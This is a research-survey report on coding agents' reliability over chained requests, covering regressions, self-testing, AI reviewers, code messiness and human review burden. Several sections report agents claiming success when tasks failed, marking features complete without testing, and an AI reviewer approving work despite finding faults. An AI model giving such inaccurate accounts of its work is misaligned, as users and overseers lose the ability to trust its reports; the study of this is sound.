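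Agents rarely repaired old mistakes without being told about them. Of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point in the first attempts, 27% later passed again, usually within a request or two. Of the 1,697 chains with a failure, 360 (21%) ended with every test passing, so more chains were complete at the end than had no failures along the way.

### How a mistake gets past the agent's own tests

The agents tested their work before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing test run failed almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% versus 8.6%). About 59% of the silent misses came after a passing run.

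An agent that overlooks a requirement when writing the code tends to leave it out of its checks too, as with the empty invoice list. The checks pass, so the agent submits the work as complete. In the next conversation, it finds the code already in the project and has no particular reason to doubt it.

Agents often don't write new tests. Cuadron and Gupta examined 300 silent misses by five models from the earlier, single-conversation runs. The agents ran the project's existing tests in 85% of these cases but wrote a test file in 22%. Existing tests can catch some regressions, but they generally can't check a newly requested feature.

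New tests can also contain the same misunderstanding as the code. When four models wrote tests from a description alone, the developers' correct solution passed only 30% to 56% of their test suites. The other suites that ran checked for something the developers' solution didn't do.

One of the chains comes from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 was to add three decorators, labels a programmer places above a function to change how Python treats it. Two of them had to register the function as a command when used alone. GPT-5.6 built this correctly. Request 9 was to let programmers stack all three on one function, with the third completing the registration.

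In its new conversation, GPT-5.6 searched the project's history for older behaviour it should keep. It found that the decorators first appeared in the latest change and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". That change was its own work on request 8. GPT-5.6 rewrote two of the decorators so that they no longer registered anything by themselves, then checked the stacked form and ran the 41 application tests, which all passed, before submitting. The held-out test for request 9 passed, but two from request 8 failed and were still failing at the end of the chain.

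About 44% of first failures in a chain included a regression, and 85% of those regressions broke a test from an earlier request in the same chain. In 38.5% of first failures, all the new request's tests passed, so the work would have passed a benchmark that ran only those tests.

Real projects would probably have fewer such regressions, because they usually keep the tests for accepted work where the next programmer can run them. The agents in the main experiment didn't have those tests and had to work out from the code alone which behaviour someone had asked for. In a version of the authorship comparison that left the tests visible, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points for the two models with reliable data.

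A different harness didn't solve the problem. Four of the models also attempted 58 chains with three other harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex, and none completed more chains than before.

### Honest error, poor checking or misrepresentation?

An agent that falsely reports that its work is complete may have checked it sensibly and still been wrong, skipped a check that would have revealed the problem, or contradicted what it had seen. All three can leave the user with the same broken feature, but they call for different remedies, and most of the available evidence isn't enough to fully distinguish them.

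GPT-5.6's work on cleo looks like an honest error. It searched for earlier behaviour to preserve and misinterpreted what it found. The researchers also describe a case in which Fable 5 ran a project's tests, saw two fail, and confirmed that they had been failing before it started. It then changed the code to pass them. But those two tests were out of date, and the held-out tests that replaced them required the opposite, so a fairly careful agent broke working code by following the tests it could see. The researchers picked both cases for clarity, so they don't indicate how often honest errors occur.

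People who build with these agents report that they check their work poorly. ZenML, a software vendor that summarises companies' experience with language models, reports an earlier finding by Anthropic that Claude tended to mark features complete without testing them from end to end, even when it had run some smaller tests. In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games. The program looked right when opened, but the characters in the finished game didn't respond to the controls, which anyone trying to play it would have noticed immediately.

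Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also ended tasks early as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle at once. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this. These posts describe what engineers noticed in their own projects, so they are good evidence that the problems occur, but they don't measure how often.

In 61% of Cuadron and Gupta's sample of 300 silent misses, the agent's last test run had passed and its closing message claimed success. The same was true of 50% of a matching sample of accepted submissions. Such a claim may be mistaken, but it is consistent with the test result the agent had just seen.

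In at least 43 of the misses (14%), a test that later failed in grading was also failing when it last appeared in the agent's own test output. So the agent had a warning before it submitted. This doesn't establish that the agent misrepresented its work, because it may have thought the failure was an old, unrelated problem, or may have told the user about it. In the cleo case, GPT-5.6 reported two failing tests that it considered unrelated.

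*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' claims with the outcome. One part of the study covers 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, in which an agent might have to change a flight or refund an order. A program checks whether the company's database ends up as it should. Advani searched the agents' closing messages for phrases such as "has been processed" and labeled a conversation a false success if the message claimed completion but the database check failed. A person reviewed 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5% of them.

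The agents failed in 1,730 conversations. Of these, 36% were false successes and 44% were honest failures, in which the agent admitted it couldn't finish or passed the customer to someone else. The wording in the rest was ambiguous. False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Overall, false successes made up about 6% of all conversations.

In a second part of the study, which is closer to coding, agents wrote code to carry out errands in simulated apps, such as making a payment or editing a playlist, and recorded success or failure at the end. Agents recorded success in 76% of the failed runs where they recorded an outcome. This figure excludes two agent designs that always recorded success. The models date from around 2024, so the rate may be quite different for current agents.

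Neither result establishes what the agents had worked out before they reported success. Advani read Qwen3-Max-Thinking's written reasoning and found that the model tended to infer that the action should have worked, then report that it had. That looks more like a failure to check than a plan to deceive, although written reasoning isn't a complete record of what caused the report. The same uncertainty applies to the misleading hand-off messages in the Microsoft experiment.

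False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail customer-service conversations but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. An agent may be less likely to claim that a phone is working when the customer can reply that it isn't. But telecoms was the only domain with this kind of check, and it differed from the others in other ways.

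### Can another agent catch the mistake?

A company might respond by having a second agent review each change. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with 1,090 pairs of solutions, 109 from each of the ten models. Each pair contained one broken and one working solution that the same model had written for the same request. All ten models reviewed every solution without being told who had written it, and they could write and run tests. Their verdicts were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

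| Reviewer | Broken solutions accepted | Working solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% |

The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted at least 77% of the broken solutions, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the working ones. Opus 5.5 was the best at telling working solutions from broken ones, but it judged both solutions correctly in only 19% of pairs.

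These reviewers would look even less useful in ordinary work, where most submissions are fine. In the chains, about 86 of every 1,000 submissions introduced a new failure. At the rates in the table, Opus 5.5 would reject about 20 of those 86 and 71 of the other 914, so nearly four out of five of its rejections would be false alarms.

The test was hard because every broken solution had already got past the agent that wrote it. A reviewer might do much better on unfinished work with obvious faults, but the mistakes the first agent misses are the ones a second reviewer most needs to find.

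Models were especially poor at finding their own mistakes. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own broken solutions but only 37% to 52% of other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. This is probably because a model tends to misread a request the same way when reviewing code as when writing it. If so, using a different company's model as the reviewer would help a little, although none of the ten models was a reliable reviewer.

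Advani also found that language models are poor judges of whether an agent had succeeded. The judges read transcripts of the customer-service conversations and rated how likely each was to be a failure. Given one false success and one real success, the best judge would rate the false one as more likely to be a failure 64% of the time. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence that the work was done.

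A much simpler program that looked for word patterns got the order right about 83% of the time. If staff could check only a tenth of the conversations, the program would lead them to 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. About half of its warnings would be false alarms. Its results also depend on how agents phrase their messages. When Advani reworded honest failure messages to sound confident, its verdicts changed in 20% to 25% of cases. Neither the program nor the judges inspected the database, which would have shown whether the tasks had succeeded.

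Anthropic had better results with a reviewer that used the finished product. In the game-maker project, one agent wrote the program while another clicked through it in a web browser as a user would. Before each stage, the two agreed on what the program should do by the end of it, in one case listing 27 criteria. The final game was playable, unlike the one a single agent had built.

As the reviewer, Claude at first found real faults, decided that they didn't matter and approved the work anyway. The engineer read its logs and rewrote its instructions several times before its verdicts seemed reasonable. In a later project, a music program built with Opus 4.6, the reviewer found that the record button switched on and off without recording any sound.

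These results are consistent with BOBA-Bench. A record button that doesn't work is much easier to notice than a small change in how a function treats an unusual input, and the engineer had tuned the reviewer to this kind of work. The comparison also covered only one game from each setup. The version with the reviewer cost more than 20 times as much and had a third agent to plan the work, so the reviewer may not account for all of the improvement.

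### What a "verification failed" message can repair

Cuadron and Gupta also tested how much an agent can recover if someone tells it that a request has failed. The basic message says that the project doesn't satisfy the previous request and asks the agent to fix it, without saying what is wrong. The agent then gets one chance to repair the work before the next request.

Results varied with the setting. In some experiments, the agent received the message in the conversation where it had made the mistake. In others, it started a new conversation with only the original request, the message and the code.

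| Setting | Models | Message | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, after one miss | Five | Failed | Repaired 29% to 45% of misses |
| Same conversation, after every failed request | Five | Failed | 8 to 16 points more chains in which every request passed, counting repairs |
| Fresh conversation, after every failed request except the last | Ten | Failed | Chains complete at the end rose from 51% to 59% |
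| Same conversation, after one miss | GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 | Failed, with the names of the failing tests | Repaired 46% and 47%, up from about 30% with the basic message |
| Fresh conversation, after one failed request | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | Failed, with the names of the failing tests | Repaired 45% and 37%, up from 17% and 13% with the basic message |

The average rose from 51% to 59%, but the models' gains varied widely. GLM-5.3 gained 22 points, while GPT-5.6 gained one. The repairs also raised the share of chains with at least one regression for every model, by 3 to 9 points, although the increase was statistically clear for only four. An agent in a fresh conversation has to work out how the code fits together before repairing it, and can break something else in the process.

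Later requests seem less likely to fail when the agent has successfully repaired an earlier mistake. In the same-conversation experiments, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a repaired mistake and 23% to 31% of the time after an unrepaired one. Part of this difference may be because the mistakes agents managed to fix were in easier parts of the project. A fresh start without the message that something was wrong didn't help, so the benefit came from that information.

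Telling an agent what is wrong works better than repeatedly telling it that something is wrong. With a basic message that something was wrong, GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its misses after one round, 44% after three, and 54% after eight. When the message named the failing tests, the model repaired 46% in one round.

In these experiments, held-out tests decided when to send the message, so it was never wrong and never missed a failure the tests could detect. A user who notices only crashes would catch fewer mistakes and probably recover less than the eight points. Users can also raise false alarms. In the same-conversation setting, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered chain completion by at most two points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit. False alarms were riskier in fresh conversations, where the agent had to look for a fault that didn't exist. When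 one in ten correct submissions was wrongly rejected, the agent made a passing test fail in 4% to 11% of the needless repairs.

Once the tests exist, running them takes little time or money. The typical check took 16 to 17 seconds, and the researchers estimate its computing cost at about a tenth of a cent. The estimate excludes the cost of writing the tests, which BOBA-Bench took from the developers' existing work.

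## Is working agent code harder to build on than human code?

Researchers disagree about whether a change that works is harder to extend if an agent wrote it. Some argue that agents write untidy code, which slows the next developer down or leads them to make mistakes. Others argue that the next developer's problems come mostly from mistakes nobody caught, and that agent code is about as good a starting point as human code once it really works. Reviewers should look closely at how agents organise their code if untidiness is the problem, but the time is better spent on tests if the problem is uncaught mistakes.

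### Agents' code gets messier as they extend it

The best evidence of untidiness comes from *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026). It gave agents 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and its existing code, but has no memory of writing that code. The agent never sees the tests. The specifications describe only the program's external behaviour, so the agent chooses how to organise the code and must build on that choice at later checkpoints.

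In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only has to find text in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have a lot to rewrite.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of untidiness. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already very complex. It relies on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. A function with no branches scores 1, and each "if" or loop adds about one more. Every function then gets a mass:

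mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of the functions with a complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has three functions. The first has a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, so its mass is 12 × √100 = 120. The second has a complexity of 6 and 25 lines, and the third has a complexity of 5 and 36 lines, so each has a mass of 30. Only the first function is above the limit, so erosion is 120 / 180, or 0.67. If a programmer split that function into two with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion would drop to zero without any change in the program's behavior, so a single function can greatly affect a small program's score.

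The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. The forty lines the agent copied into the invoice export would count as duplicates.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines and a complexity of 13 to 240 lines and a complexity of 92 by the eighth checkpoint. The agent had replaced Python's standard tool for reading command-line options with its own loop, which had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

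For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to up to 30 versions of each of 473 open-source Python projects.

| | Human projects | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 53% | 77% |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0053 | 0.0264 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0022 | 0.0144 |

The gap is large, but the two groups were doing different work. Many of the human projects are mature ones that people have revised for years. The agents wrote new programs in a few sessions and were prompted only to satisfy the specification. Each new feature also makes up a larger share of a new program than of an established one, so a new program's scores can change faster.

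The verbosity patterns came partly from observing agents, so they are more likely to catch agents' habits than people's. But this bias can't explain why the agents' code got worse over the runs, because duplication grew by 96% while the density of pattern matches barely changed.

Untidiness also varied between models. Average erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5, which is within the normal range for human projects, but rose from 0.70 to 0.76 over three versions of Claude Opus. Newer models may differ.

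### Does the mess cause later failures?

No agent solved any of the 36 problems from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed only 14.8% of checkpoints. A program passes a checkpoint only if it also passes every test from the earlier ones, so a single early mistake can make it fail all the later checkpoints, whether or not the code is messy. When only the new tests counted, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1%. So at nearly half of the checkpoints where it passed the new tests, it failed an older one.

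Agents did hardly any worse after a checkpoint with high erosion, which suggests that untidy structure was not causing their failures. The correlation between erosion and the pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.018, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Across nine versions of the measure, with different complexity limits and weights for length, the strongest correlation was −0.136. The number of lines of code was more closely related to the pass rate, at −0.212. Erosion had a stronger correlation with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.167), but the number of lines predicted that cost much better (0.502).

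A correlation can miss a real effect, for example if stronger agents write messier code. A better test would be to change the tidiness and see what happens. Orlanski and colleagues came close to this by prompting three models to keep their code clean and avoid oversized functions, long chains of conditions and trivial wrappers, among other things. The table shows each model's results with the ordinary prompt and then the tidiness prompt.

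| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to a third. That roughly matches the drop in verbosity (28% to 36%) but understates the drop in erosion (34% to 58%). The code started out cleaner but then deteriorated at about the same pace as before, except for GPT-5.4's code, which ended up cleaner than it began. Another prompt, which asked the agents to plan before writing, reduced erosion less and lowered the pass rate by an average of 3.6 points.

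These agents wrote much tidier code but passed no more checkpoints. This is evidence, though not decisive, against messy structure being the main cause of their failures. GPT-5.5's drop of 5.6 points is only 11 checkpoints. The prompt also discouraged unusual defensive checks, and some of the hidden tests covered error handling. The agents may have left out a few checks that those tests needed, which could have masked a benefit from better structure.

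Other experiments on messy code give mixed results. *Your AI Agent Has a Code Quality Problem*, an engineer's blog post, describes a January 2026 study by Lund University and CodeScene, a company that sells code-analysis tools. The study found that AI agents break messy code 15% to 30% more often than cleaner code. But in a separate experiment of 660 trials with Claude Code, cleaner code made no difference to the pass rate, though the agent used 7% to 8% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and went back to files it had already opened 34% less often. Agents may be able to work successfully in messy code but need more tokens and more rereading to do it.

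### The same task on human and agent code

None of this establishes whether an agent's code is a worse starting point than a person's. For that, researchers have to give an agent the same task on both. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, did so with a method called CodeThread, which turns an ordinary benchmark task into two steps:

1. The researchers take a task from an existing benchmark and delete the code inside the relevant functions, leaving only their names and inputs.
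2. An agent rewrites the missing code from a description. The researchers keep its version only if it passes the tests of existing behaviour and hasn't already solved the benchmark's original issue.
3. The same model then tries to resolve that issue twice, once starting from the agent's version and once from the developers' version.

Both versions pass the same tests at the start, so a difference in the final results should reflect something those tests didn't measure. Patel and colleagues ran four models on tasks from four benchmarks. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, when a model worked on agent code instead of human code. It includes only the tasks that all four models reached.

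| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The models did worse on agent code than on human code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points. Across each model's full set of tasks, the largest drop was 13.8 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual.

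FeatBench has only 16 tasks in this comparison, so GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points amounts to two tasks and Claude's gain to one. Each model also attempted each version only once, and an agent can easily solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

The combined results are more reliable. Across about 2,500 pairs of attempts, the model succeeded only on the human code in 292 and only on the agent code in 162. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it means the success rate was about five percentage points lower on agent code. The average drop was 8.2 points for refactoring tasks (which reorganise code without changing what it does), 6.3 for new features and 4.1 for bug fixes.

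### Small differences in behaviour

Patel and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the cases with complete data to find what distinguished the 292 cases from the 162. The model included four measures of the code's complexity and length, the location of the edits, the difficulty of the task, and whether the agent's version handled bad input or errors differently from the developers' version.

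When the two versions had different results, the odds that the agent's did worse were 1.83 times as high if its starting code handled input and errors differently from the developers' code. For example, a 55% chance would become a 69% chance. The complexity of the agent's starting code didn't help to predict which version would do better.

Suppose the invoicing program has a function that looks up a customer. If the customer doesn't exist, the developers' version stops with an error, while the agent's version returns an empty result. The existing tests look up only real customers, so both versions pass. The next task is to show a warning for an unknown customer, and the obvious way is to catch the error. With the agent's version, the warning never appears because the function doesn't raise an error.

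This is the clearest clue in the study, but it accounts for only some of the failures. An AI judge examined 262 cases in which the second task succeeded only when built on the human code, and the agent's version had behaved or worked differently from the start. The difference remained unchanged after the second task in 86% of these cases, but the judge traced the failing test to it in only 21%. Most of the other failures remain unexplained. A person checked 50 of the judge's labels for how the agent's code handled input and errors and confirmed 48, but that check didn't cover the judge's verdicts on what caused each failure.

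The result for complexity is also uncertain. The estimated odds ratio for cyclomatic complexity was 0.92, where 1 means no effect, but the data are compatible with values from 0.53 to 1.61, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

One of the differences may have come from the experiment itself. The agents worked from descriptions written by a language model. In Patel and colleagues' printed example, the description requires an error when two inputs don't match, but none of its four implementation steps includes that check. An agent that followed the description carefully could have added a check that the developers' code didn't have. The tests for the second task also came from the original projects, so they may sometimes have favoured the developers' way of reporting an error over an equally sensible one.

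### What happens when nobody removes the mistakes

CodeThread discards agent code that fails the existing tests. SWE-Maintain, which Pan and colleagues released in October 2026, keeps it.

The benchmark has 100 episodes drawn from 50 Python projects. Each episode has three tasks based on changes from one project's history. An agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes, as in SWE-bench, and once starting from its own. Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, including Claude Code, with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which produced 1,996 pairs of attempts at the later tasks.

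The agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when they started from their own code than from human code, and the loss appeared in all ten combinations of system and model. This is unlikely to be chance. On the first task, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction. The loss also grew, from an average of 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. When success also required passing all the tests from earlier tasks, the loss was 14.0 points.

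Pan and colleagues then separated the tasks by whether the agent's starting code passed those earlier tests.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs of tasks | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Change in new tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |
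| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |

The 1.9% is low partly because an agent could succeed only by repairing an old failure that nobody had mentioned. But the last column counts only the new task, and there too the loss was mostly in projects with inherited failures. These projects made up 68% of the pairs and lost 7.6 points, so they account for more than nine tenths of the overall 5.6-point loss.

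In one episode, Claude Code had to enable a library to read a list of code changes from text. Its code dropped the line-ending characters when it split the text into lines, and it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to accept text in another part of the library. The agent found its earlier code, reused the same method and failed again. When it started the second task from the developers' version of the earlier code, it used a method that worked.

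Agents had no such trouble with code that passed. Pan and colleagues removed tasks that the earlier work had already solved and a few they couldn't check. In the remaining tasks, agents ended with every test passing 2.7 percentage points more often when they built on their own code than on the developers', a difference small enough to be chance. The data rule out a disadvantage of more than half a point on this measure. They are less conclusive for the new task alone, where agents did 1.1 points worse on their own code and the true loss could be as large as 3.8 points.

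Agents also didn't need many more tokens to build on their own code than on human code. When they succeeded from both starting points, they typically used about 3% more tokens on their own code, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenHands, an open-source system, was the exception, using 19% more.

"Inherited failure" covers several problems. In 28% of the failing projects, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, so the next task began with something missing. Another 26% had failures involving missing names or functions whose inputs didn't match the tests. Only 38% had code that ran but gave wrong answers. In this last group, Pan and colleagues found that agents' success rate on new tasks was still 4.4 percentage points lower when they started from their own code than from human code, with a plausible range of 1.0 to 7.7.

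The 68% figure is probably much too high for everyday work. The typical instruction was only 24 words long, and nearly half of the instructions were based on short notes developers had written to label their changes. BOBA-Bench had longer descriptions and mostly stronger agents, which introduced a new failure in only 9% of requests. But its comparison of verified code gave a similar result: agents did only about one point worse on their own work than on the developers'.

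### Can both experiments be right?

CodeThread found a loss of about five points from building on agent code that passed its tests, but SWE-Maintain found no clear loss. Differences in the tasks could explain much of the gap between the two results.

In CodeThread, the agent had rewritten the functions that the next task was about. In SWE-Maintain, flaws in earlier code had fewer chances to hinder the agent, because 55 of the 200 later tasks had nothing to do with the earlier ones, and only 61% changed a file that the developers had changed earlier in the episode.

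The changes in SWE-Maintain were also smaller, typically 17 lines in one file. CodeThread's tasks from SWE-Bench Pro averaged about five files and eleven functions, and the combined loss was about six points. On SWE-bench Verified, where the edits are much smaller, the combined loss was about three points. SWE-Maintain can't rule out a loss of that size on new tasks. The experiments also used different models, and the four in CodeThread were mostly older.

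Neither experiment suggests that complex code makes the next agent more likely to fail. Pan and colleagues examined six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including their size, their complexity and how much other code depended on them. None predicted which working code would cause problems later, but with only 36 such cases, the researchers could easily have missed a link. Simpler code was more common in cases where agents succeeded only from their own version. Agents were also more likely to do so when their earlier change had reached functions that the next task needed.

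The most plausible reading is that agents' code does become messier, but most of the measured harm to the next agent comes from how the code behaves. Existing tests would expose some of these problems, but no test covers others, such as the different treatment of errors in CodeThread.

Another episode from SWE-Maintain falls into the second group. Claude Code had to make a library for reading schedules work with Python 3, which had dropped a command called xrange. The developers defined xrange once for the whole file, so any code in it could keep using the name. The agent replaced xrange only in the function it was working on. Both solutions passed the tests for that task and the next one. By the third task, the file contained newer code that also used xrange. That code worked with the developers' solution but crashed with the agent's, causing 8 of 10 tests to fail.

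The agent's code was reasonably tidy and passed the tests. The agent had fixed what the task's tests exercised but missed the wider requirement that everything in the file should work with Python 3. However, the experiment may exaggerate the damage, because the people who wrote the newer code already had the developers' definition of xrange to use. If the project had accepted the agent's version instead, they would probably have noticed that xrange didn't exist and used something else.

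Pan and colleagues advise projects to protect later maintenance by keeping earlier tests passing rather than by reviewing agents' code for style or structure. Their advice about style seems reasonable for small projects like theirs. But a reviewer can still check things the tests can't, such as what the code does with a missing customer or an unexpected value, and whether a fix covers every place that needs it.

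### Larger projects and longer histories

These experiments are too short to test technical debt well, because debt takes time to build up. CodeThread has two steps, SWE-Maintain has three and SlopCodeBench has at most eight. If untidy code made each change take 1% more effort than the one before, nobody would notice after three changes, but after 50, the next change would take about 64% more effort than the first. SWE-Maintain's estimate of extra effort isn't precise enough to rule out a 1% effect.

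The projects were also small. Half of those in SWE-Maintain had fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, which an agent can read in full before it starts. The second copy of the overdue rule would be much easier to miss in a program with a million lines. Program length was strongly linked to cost in SlopCodeBench, which is a reason to expect more trouble as projects grow, and agents that duplicate code make them grow faster.

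Programmers who build large systems with agents disagree about how serious this is. Fowler (2026), in *Recent Changes*, quotes Steve Yegge, who argues that any model will eventually build a system it can't maintain if people let it. "Fable 5 finally outbuilt itself, and flailed on me for a week," Yegge wrote in September 2026. He expected the next version, Fable 5.1, to fix the problem, but only for a while. "Uncle Bob" Martin had spent months building strict controls to keep agents' code maintainable. He reported the same month that the agents had improved so much that he might hardly need those controls.

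The consultancy Thoughtworks had a team spend a week building an airline application without anyone writing code by hand. According to Rachel Laycock, who works there, the team finished about 80% of it. The application ran, but its automated checks failed so often that people might have started ignoring them. She couldn't say whether the parts of the program were too entangled, too many agents were working at once, or changes were arriving faster than the checks could finish. Fowler told her that nobody will know whether a heavily agent-built system works until it has been in production for a while and survived a few rounds of change.

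The experiments also use almost nothing but tests of behaviour to judge the next task, and a program that has become slower or less secure could pass them all. *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) notes that people who report on the large amounts of code their agents have written rarely discuss performance or security.

### When the next developer is a person

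In all three benchmarks, an agent does the next piece of work, and a person might cope differently. An agent can read a 240-line function in seconds and search a whole project for copies of a rule, while a programmer may take an hour to follow the function and never think to look for a second copy. But a programmer who has worked on a project for years may know that a missing customer is supposed to cause an error, even if nobody wrote it down.

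*Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment by Borg and colleagues, is the best evidence on how easily human developers can build on AI-assisted code. Nearly all of its 151 participants were professional developers. In the first stage, developers added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new developers each received one of these versions at random and extended it without AI.

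The new developers did not do clearly better or worse with the AI-assisted code. But when the first developer habitually used AI, the code from the second stage scored slightly higher on CodeHealth, CodeScene's measure of how easy code is to maintain. Borg and colleagues describe the overall result as cautiously reassuring.

This is a fairer test of maintenance than a complexity score, because people had to do the work. But it concerns assistants supervised by developers, who could discard a clumsy suggestion before anyone else saw it, rather than agents that decide for themselves when a task is finished. The task was also a single feature in one application, and much more capable tools have since replaced those assistants. The newer tools could produce better code, or they could encourage people to read less of it.

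Borg and colleagues worry more about the volume of code than about individual pieces of it. They ask how people will cope with everything AI helps them produce, and whether heavy reliance on it will lead to "cognitive debt", in which developers understand less and less of their own software. An experiment that gives every participant a small, unfamiliar program can't measure this loss of understanding, because the participants didn't know the program beforehand.

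The missing experiment would compare people extending code that agents wrote autonomously with people extending human-written code. Patel and colleagues considered adding it to CodeThread but decided it would require recruiting too many developers.

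## Which costs appear later in real projects, and who bears them?

Agents in the maintenance experiments handled at most 20 changes in a row, often in small projects. Real projects go on for years, and their records include what people had to do after an agent submitted its work. But the comparisons are less controlled, because developers choose when to use AI and what to use it for. The first extra work comes within hours or days, when somebody has to read the agent's change.

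### Who reads an agent's pull request?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a rough sign of popularity). About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had reviews only from AI tools. A person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

Those figures depend heavily on which projects the agents were working in. The picture changes when the comparison covers only projects that had pull requests from both agents and people:

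| | Agents' pull requests (9,616) | People's pull requests (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviews only from AI tools | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| A person took part | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Direct review comments by people, per 100 pull requests | 43 | 74 |
| Share of people's comments that gave orders to an agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

People took part about equally often, but on agents' work, a larger share of their comments told an agent what to do and a smaller share addressed the change itself. Even the "direct" comments include thanks and "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), so counting them overstates how much code people examined. But a maintainer can also read a change closely and approve it without commenting, and these data don't capture that. Duma and colleagues also didn't adjust for the size of the changes, and smaller changes need fewer comments.

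A project that merges its agents' patches without review saves time at first but keeps any problems in them. The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests.

When people do review AI-generated code, they seem to take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. This is compatible with the smaller number of direct comments, since asking an agent for a fix and checking the result adds a round but not much discussion.

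The broadest evidence from companies comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. It estimated the effects of AI tools from differences in when firms adopted them. Agents made programmers more productive at coding, but the gain didn't fully carry through to the firms' software output. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells engineering analytics and checked the manuscript only for confidential information.

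When changes take longer to review, a team may merge no more of them with agents than it did without. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week, each takes an hour to review, and the team has 12 hours a week for review. Agents double the number of changes to 20, but each now takes 1.2 hours to review. The team can still merge only 10 a week (12 ÷ 1.2), and the other 10 wait.

### Feeling faster and being faster

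Developers can also misjudge how much time they lose to AI during the task itself. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers. They worked on large, mature projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

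Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The trial measured some of what a test suite misses. Developers counted the time they spent revising their work after review, and their projects had high standards, so untidy or incomplete code added to the time they recorded. The trial didn't include reviewers' time or anything that went wrong after the merge.

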